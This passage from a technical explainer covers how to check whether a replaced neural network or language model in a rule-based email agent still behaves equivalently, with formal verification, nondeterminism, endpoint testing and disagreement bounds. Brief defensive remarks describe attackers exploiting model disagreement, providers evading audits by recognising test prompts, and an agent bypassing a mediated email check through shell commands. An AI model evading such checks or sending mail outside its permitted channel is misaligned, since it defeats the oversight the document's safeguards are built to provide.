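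In the 2021 experiments, ReluDiff quickly verified ACAS Xu networks whose weights had been cut to fewer digits, an average change of about 0.00009. For retrained networks, whose weights had changed by about 0.48 on average, it was much slower than NNEquiv and timed out for small values of ε. VeryDiff is also weaker on retrained networks, though less so. On small networks that classify rice grains, tracking the difference added 37 proofs to the 199 that both versions of VeryDiff found for pruned networks, but only 8 to the 339 for networks that were pruned and retrained. Teuber and colleagues also found that the advantage shrinks when networks have four hidden layers instead of two.

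Test accuracy doesn't measure how much two networks differ, because they can make the same number of mistakes on different images. One MNIST network had an accuracy of 96.54 per cent both before and after 21 per cent of its weights were removed and it was trained further.

Differential verification compares two networks neuron by neuron, which may not make sense if one of them was trained from scratch. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged, but differential verification would then compare each of them with the wrong neuron in the other network. NNEquiv and MILPEquiv don't pair neurons, so they can compare networks with different structures, though only small ones.

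### Agreement where the old network was confident

Tracking the difference helps with ε-equivalence but not with top-1 equivalence, which many rule engines need. On the retrained MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved 1,401 cases of top-1 equivalence with the third zonotope and 1,433 without it. This is because the old network may rank a class first by only a small margin, and even a tight bound on the difference then usually allows the new network to rank another class first.

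Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, δ-top-1 equivalence. It requires the new network to choose the same class as the old one on every input where the old one's confidence is at least δ. Confidence is computed with the softmax function, which turns raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. If a class has confidence of at least δ, every rival has at most 1 − δ, so its raw output exceeds each rival's by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9, this gap is at least about 2.2.

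In the MNIST experiments, ε was 1, so a proof of ε-equivalence means that the lead of one output over another can change by at most 2. The new network therefore chooses the same digit wherever the old one was at least 90 per cent confident.

VeryDiff had less success proving δ-top-1 equivalence over much larger regions. The networks sort particle collisions into five classes and have 16 inputs and two to four hidden layers of 20 to 80 neurons. Out of 1,600 questions with a ten-minute limit, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 77 and found counterexamples in 1,427, while α,β-CROWN proved equivalence in 18. Many of the counterexamples were to be expected, because pruning had reduced the accuracy of some networks from about 75 per cent to about 35. In one of the better cases, VeryDiff took 300 seconds to prove agreement at δ = 0.9 for a network that had lost 10 per cent of its neurons.

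This guarantee is hard for a running agent to use because it depends on the old network's confidence, which the agent no longer computes. Having a rule add `flagged` only at a confidence of at least 0.9 doesn't avoid the problem, because the new network may choose the same class with a confidence of 0.88. An ε-bound is easier to use, since the agent can check whether the new network's lead exceeds 2ε.

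### Quantised networks

Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits by rounding them to multiples of a fixed step and limiting them to a fixed range. With a step of 0.25, a weight of 0.9 becomes 1. Quantised networks often round the values between layers too, so each layer adds its own rounding errors.

*QEBVerif* (2022) bounds the quantization error by differential analysis, then runs an exact but slower search if that bound is too loose. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, treat rounding and cutting off as one operation, which halves the number of new error variables. They tested their method on ACAS Xu against a fast form of QEBVerif's differential analysis. For the two smallest input regions, their more precise version gave error bounds that were 70 to 85 per cent narrower on average, in 65 to 80 per cent less time. A simpler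 version was about 300 times faster than QEBVerif's analysis.

For larger regions, QEBVerif gave the tighter bounds. This may be partly because Debbas and colleagues bound the two networks separately and then subtract. In the one-neuron example, the error from separate bounds also grows with the range of x.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, consider worst-case proofs too strict, because one rare input can rule out a compressed network that is otherwise fine. Their tool tries to certify that the original and compressed networks' outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the input region. It handles quantised and pruned networks, and replaces each removed neuron with one that always outputs zero so that the two networks' layers still match.

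The certified probability can be far below the real one. In an example from the paper, x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the difference between the networks lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. The method certifies that the difference stays within 0.5 with probability at least 0.236, compared with 0.139 for an older method. But the lower limit falls below −0.5 only when x is less than about −0.56, so the real probability is at least about 0.78.

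The agent's messages may also cluster in the part of the region where the networks disagree, so that part's share of the region can understate its share of the messages. Someone who wants a flagged message to go out can search for that part. A worst-case bound is therefore safer for a rule that guards against attackers.

### Inside and outside the region

All these proofs hold only for inputs in X. The networks max(0, x) and max(0, 0.9x) differ by at most 0.1 on [0, 1], but at x = 5 they differ by 0.5. The bounds are computed from the input range. A wider range allows larger differences and leaves more neurons that can be either on or off.

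For ACAS Xu, a region is a box in five dimensions, so a manageable number of boxes may cover the situations that matter. Images are harder to cover. The MNIST regions surround 100 reference images. In some, every pixel may change by at most 3 to 6 units, and in others, 15 to 24 chosen pixels may take any value while the rest stay fixed. A newly written digit will almost certainly lie outside all of them. More computing time would not always help, because pruning changes a network's behaviour on some inputs, and a large region is likely to include one of them.

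An agent can at least test whether an input lies in the region and use the old network if it doesn't. For a box, the test takes one comparison per limit. If the agent's actions affect its later inputs, it has to repeat the test for each new input.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. According to Teuber and colleagues, none of the available equivalence tools comes with a principled argument that its results still hold under rounding. A score very close to 0.5 could fall on different sides of the threshold on different hardware. The tools can also have bugs. In 13 cases, the verifier Marabou returned a false counterexample for networks that all the other tools had proved equivalent.

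### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which are much harder to analyse than the networks above. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, attribute this partly to self-attention, the step in which a transformer weighs the parts of its input against each other. Self-attention multiplies together values that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. The errors from approximating these products cause frequent false alarms, even when a tool examines only one transformer.

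The theoretical limits are also stricter for transformers. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies a simplified kind of transformer in which each attention step selects a single position in the input. Deciding whether two of them accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with their size. The paper also cites a proof that verification is undecidable for transformers with softmax attention if their numerical precision is unlimited. A deployed model has fixed precision and a maximum input length, so one could in principle test every input, but there are far too many.

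Researchers have proved equivalence for small parts of neural networks. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extracts circuits, the parts of a model that carry out one task, such as choosing the closing quotation mark that matches an opening one. For small circuits, a solver verified functional equivalence on a stated, bounded set of inputs. Sparse circuits often came close to exact agreement but failed on inputs outside the data used to extract them. For the task of choosing the right type of bracket, the only exact circuit kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, so extraction had not simplified the model.

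For large models, there are proofs for replacements that change the code that runs a model but not its weights. Engineers often make such changes, for example to spread the work over several processors. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) presents Emerge, a tool that represents both versions as graphs of operations and applies rewrite rules to show that they compute the same function. One such rule might be that A(B + C) equals AB + AC. These rules can't show that a model is equivalent to a retrained or quantised copy, because the two compute different functions. For those replacements, maintainers have to rely on evidence from sampled behaviour.

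## What can be shown when a language model inside the agent is replaced?

Suppose the email agent asks a language model to read each message and answer "flagged" or "clean". A small program, the reader, produces the fact `flagged` if the answer is "flagged" and no fact if it is "clean". The rules then determine whether the agent sends the message. Now suppose the model's provider retires the model and offers a newer version.

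The old and new language models are very unlikely to be exactly equivalent, because they were trained differently and the range of possible messages is open-ended. Even the old model may give different answers to the same message.

### One model, many answers

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws the next token according to these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same input should give the same text every time.

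In practice, a language model often gives different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test that asked the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

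The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see or control. Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, previously a common explanation, plays no part when a language model computes its scores.

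These rounding differences are tiny, so they change the chosen token only if the two highest scores are close, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. The email model would treat clear cases consistently but might flag a borderline message at one time and pass it at another. The risk is greater if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy.

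How often batching changes a model's output text varies. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through a smaller Qwen model alone and in four kinds of batch. Only the batch of eight identical prompts changed the text, starting at token 58. This confirms that the effect exists but gives no estimate of its frequency.

An operator can remove the effect by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This made all 1,000 texts about Feynman identical. In a separate speed test with the smaller model, it raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an approach with less overhead, LLM-42, which verifies tokens and redoes them where necessary only for requests that need reproducible answers. With reproducible answers, a maintainer can rule out server load as the reason two models disagree,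 although the models may still disagree for other reasons.

At higher temperatures, even two runs of the same model sometimes disagree. If a model flags a certain message with probability 0.9, two independent runs give different answers with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent. A maintainer who compares the old model with the new one should therefore also compare the old model with itself, to avoid mistaking ordinary randomness for an effect of the replacement.

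### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Two models with random outputs can be called equivalent if they give every output the same probability. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests this for models that users reach through an endpoint, an internet address that accepts prompts and returns text. The test collects answers to the same prompts from both endpoints and counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the models are equivalent, an answer from one should resemble the other model's answers as much as those from its own model.

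Suppose that the models give one-word answers, and that the answer to a certain message is "flagged" with probability 0.9 for the old model and 0.8 for the new one. Two answers from the old model match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two from the new model with probability 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.74. The test statistic estimates 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02, a quantity that would be zero for identical models. To judge whether an estimate is large enough to matter, one can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often chance alone produces a value at least as large.

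Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that had been quantised or watermarked (altered so that their text is recognisable later). They used 25 prompts, with an average of 10 answers per prompt from each version, and set the false alarm rate at 5 per cent. The median power, or probability of detecting a real change, was 77.4 per cent. The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected almost every swap between different models, but missed a quarter of the swaps between Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.1 70B, a model almost nine times as large.

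They then compared 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with the weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

Passing the test is weak evidence that two models are interchangeable. With a power of 77 per cent, it misses nearly a quarter of the changes. It also compares each position in the answers separately, so it can't detect a change in how the words are combined. Suppose one model answers "flagged, hold" half the time and "clean, send" the other half, while another answers "flagged, send" and "clean, hold" equally often. In both models, each word appears in its position half the time, so the test finds no difference, even though the second model sends the messages it flags and holds the ones it calls clean.

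To get positive evidence that the models are similar, the maintainer can reverse the test by assuming that they differ by more than a stated margin and checking whether the data refute this. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) concerns such tests. The maintainer still has to choose a margin that is meaningful for the agent.

A dishonest provider can also evade such tests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the test of Gao and colleagues detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time. For a larger model, detection fell to the level of chance when 20 per cent of the answers came from a quantised version. A provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Comparing texts directly doesn't help, because none of the answers to 100 prompts at temperature zero exactly matched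 those of the same model on the researchers' own machines.

Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust remedy. It can attest which model is running, and it reduced throughput by less than 3 per cent when the server handled 64 requests at once. But attestation can't show how a new model will behave.

Log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible tokens, reveal much smaller changes than text does. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x", requests one token, and compares the average log probabilities at different times. The test can detect a single step of further training. Running it hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the test of Gao and colleagues. The researchers tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and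 found, for example, nine likely changes among 14 endpoints of the provider Fireworks. However, only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes in a model from its text output alone. They look for prompts on which two tokens almost tie for the highest score. At a temperature of 0.01, a model picks each of two tied tokens half the time. If a small change raises one score by 0.05, the model picks that token 99.3 per cent of the time. When one token leads by a point, the same change has no visible effect. They found suitable prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tested.

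The same idea applies to test messages for the email agent. A test suite of obvious cases, run at temperature zero, will miss many small changes to the model, so it should include borderline messages too.

All these tests are more useful for detecting a silent change than for approving a deliberate one, because a maintainer who installs a new version already knows that its output probabilities differ. They still help because evidence about a model applies only while the endpoint serves that model, and a cheap hourly check can show when to collect new evidence.

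### Right answers that a new version gets wrong

A new version of a language model may be better on average and still fail on cases the old one handled correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls these cases negative flips and compares successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, GSM8K and MATH contain mathematical problems, and HumanEval contains programming tasks.

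| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Old model's right answers that the new one got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | MMLU-Pro | +8.2 | 274 of 999 (27.4%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | GSM8K | +12.7 | 132 of 559 (23.6%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | GSM8K | +9.2 | 45 of 1,075 (4.2%) |
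| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | HumanEval | +1.2 | 15 of 125 (12.0%) |

In the first row, Qwen2 answered 999 of 3,000 questions correctly and Qwen2.5 answered 1,245. Both answered the same 725 questions correctly, so Qwen2.5 gained 520 correct answers and lost 274. Accuracy rose by 8 percentage points, but correctness changed on 794 questions, more than a quarter of the test.

These rates probably overstate the problem for stronger models on easier tasks. A model that answers only a third of the questions correctly may have got some of them right by luck, and a new version will get some of those wrong. Fewer correct answers were lost where the old model was already strong. On GSM8K, Qwen3 failed on only 31 (2.6 per cent) of the 1,196 problems that Qwen2.5 had solved. Sheng and Lu also treat answers at temperature zero as reproducible, so server effects like those in the Feynman experiment could have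 caused some of the flips.

Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model, that an agent could use to decide when to run the old one instead. No sign worked best for every task and update. In three trials, they sent the riskiest 10 per cent of cases to the old model. The better sign in each trial caught between 29 and 40 per cent of the negative flips, but accuracy clearly improved in only one trial, because the old model also got wrong some cases that the new one would have got right. With a proven ε-bound, by contrast, the agent can identify every input on which a threshold decision might change.

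*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied six families of models that judge search results and found that reverting a successful upgrade could cause far more regressions than the upgrade had. Regression rates also depended on the prompt, so a maintainer should test the new model with the agent's own prompts.

A change in output format can change the agent's behaviour even if the model's answer is right. In a small manual study of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version wrapped its output in an extra object and others added explanations to output that should have contained only code. Suppose the new email model correctly flags a message, but the code that reads its output doesn't recognise the format and adds no fact. Default negation then makes `not flagged` true, and the agent sends the message.

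The maintainer can prevent this by having the reader add the fact `checked` whenever it recognises the answer and changing the rule to `send ← checked, not flagged`. The agent then doesn't send the message if the answer is unreadable.

### What 3,000 matching decisions establish

For the agent, the wording of an answer matters less than the decision that follows. *RADE* (2026) therefore measures the disagreement rate, the probability that two versions of a system respond to the same request with different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or authorising an action. It recommends testing each update on a permanent set of cases and on a new set drawn from different conditions.

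Suppose a maintainer draws 3,000 messages independently from the agent's normal mail and both versions make the same decision on all of them. If the true disagreement rate is d, the probability of this result is (1 − d)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when d is 0.1 per cent and lower when d is higher. The maintainer can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that d is at most about 0.1 per cent. In general, n samples without a disagreement give a bound of about 3/n. A single disagreement among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

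Because an agent makes many decisions, even a low disagreement rate can change its behaviour. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the probability of at least one difference in 1,000 independent decisions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To reduce this to 5 per cent, the disagreement rate must be about 0.005 per cent, and establishing that with 95 per cent confidence takes about 58,400 samples, all of them matching. The result would cover only 1,000 decisions, which a busy agent might make in a day.

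The samples must also be independent. If the 3,000 messages are copies of 100 newsletters with different names filled in, and the models treat all copies of a newsletter alike, the maintainer has only 100 independent samples and a bound of about 3 per cent. The bound is invalid if the maintainer adjusts the new model's prompt until the model passes on these messages and then counts them as evidence.

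Even a valid bound applies only to messages like those in the sample. Suppose one message in 2,000 is in Portuguese and the two models disagree on all of these. The disagreement rate is 0.05 per cent, and a sample of 3,000 has a 22 per cent chance of containing no Portuguese messages. If the company then opens an office in Brazil and a fifth of its mail is in Portuguese, the disagreement rate rises to at least 20 per cent.

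If no kind of message becomes more than w times as common, the bound grows by at most a factor of w. Here, Portuguese messages became 400 times as common, which raises the bound from 0.1 to 40 per cent. The sample gives no bound for messages that could never have appeared in it.

An attacker can raise the disagreement rate to as much as 100 per cent by finding one message that the old model flags and the new one doesn't, then sending it repeatedly. Even without an attacker, the new model can change its own inputs. If it words its emails differently, people will reply differently, and the old logs won't contain such replies.

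### Guarantees that hold for any model output

Proof is still possible for the rules around the model, because the model's answer reaches them only as facts produced by the reader. For any model answer, the reader with the `checked` fact can produce only three results: no fact, `checked` alone, or `checked` with `flagged`. If the rules have no other inputs, a maintainer can compare two rule sets by trying these three cases. If both have the same answer sets in each case, they agree for every text a model could write.

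In general, if two rule sets are uniformly equivalent relative to all the facts that the model and the agent's other sources can supply, a maintainer can replace one with the other whatever the model outputs.

This also holds for long conversations in which the model's answers are random. If both versions of the agent run with the same model and the same random draws, they send the same first prompt and receive the same facts. Their rules then have the same answer sets, so they take the same action. The next prompt is therefore also the same, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. Every possible run therefore has the same probability under both rule sets.

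The argument requires several things:

- The comparison must cover the agent's complete rule set, including any rule that derives `flagged` from `send`.
- The agent must choose among answer sets in a way that doesn't depend on how the rules are written or how long the solver takes.
- The model must not see the rules. If its prompt contains their text, a harmless rewrite can change its answers.
- The model must supply only facts. If it can add rules, the maintainer needs strong equivalence.

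This guarantee concerns changes to the rules. When the model changes, the facts may change, and the agent may act differently. The maintainer can still preserve particular properties by checking every proposed action against rules, as a gateway with Cedar policies does. For example, if the check blocks every attempt to send a flagged message, no flagged message goes out. The proof of this doesn't depend on the model, so it remains valid when the model changes.

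It makes three assumptions. The first is complete mediation, which means that every action passes through the check. If the agent can also run shell commands, it may be able to send mail without using the email tool. Years of logs without a violation don't rule this out, because the old model may never have sent mail that way and a new one might.

The second assumption is that the check receives correct facts. If the language model sets `flagged`, the new model may flag fewer messages, and confidential mail will then go out even though the rule still holds as written.

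The third is that the rules can express the property. They can limit an amount or exclude a recipient, but they can't easily require an email to be accurate or polite. Blocking also can't make the model do something useful. The rules can guarantee a response only if they can produce it themselves, for instance by passing a message to a person if the model hasn't dealt with it within an hour.

Even when all three assumptions hold, users may notice the change. Suppose 2 of every 100 messages from the old model were flagged, compared with 40 of every 100 from the new one. The check blocks every flagged message in both cases, but with the new model someone has to deal with 20 times as many blocked messages.
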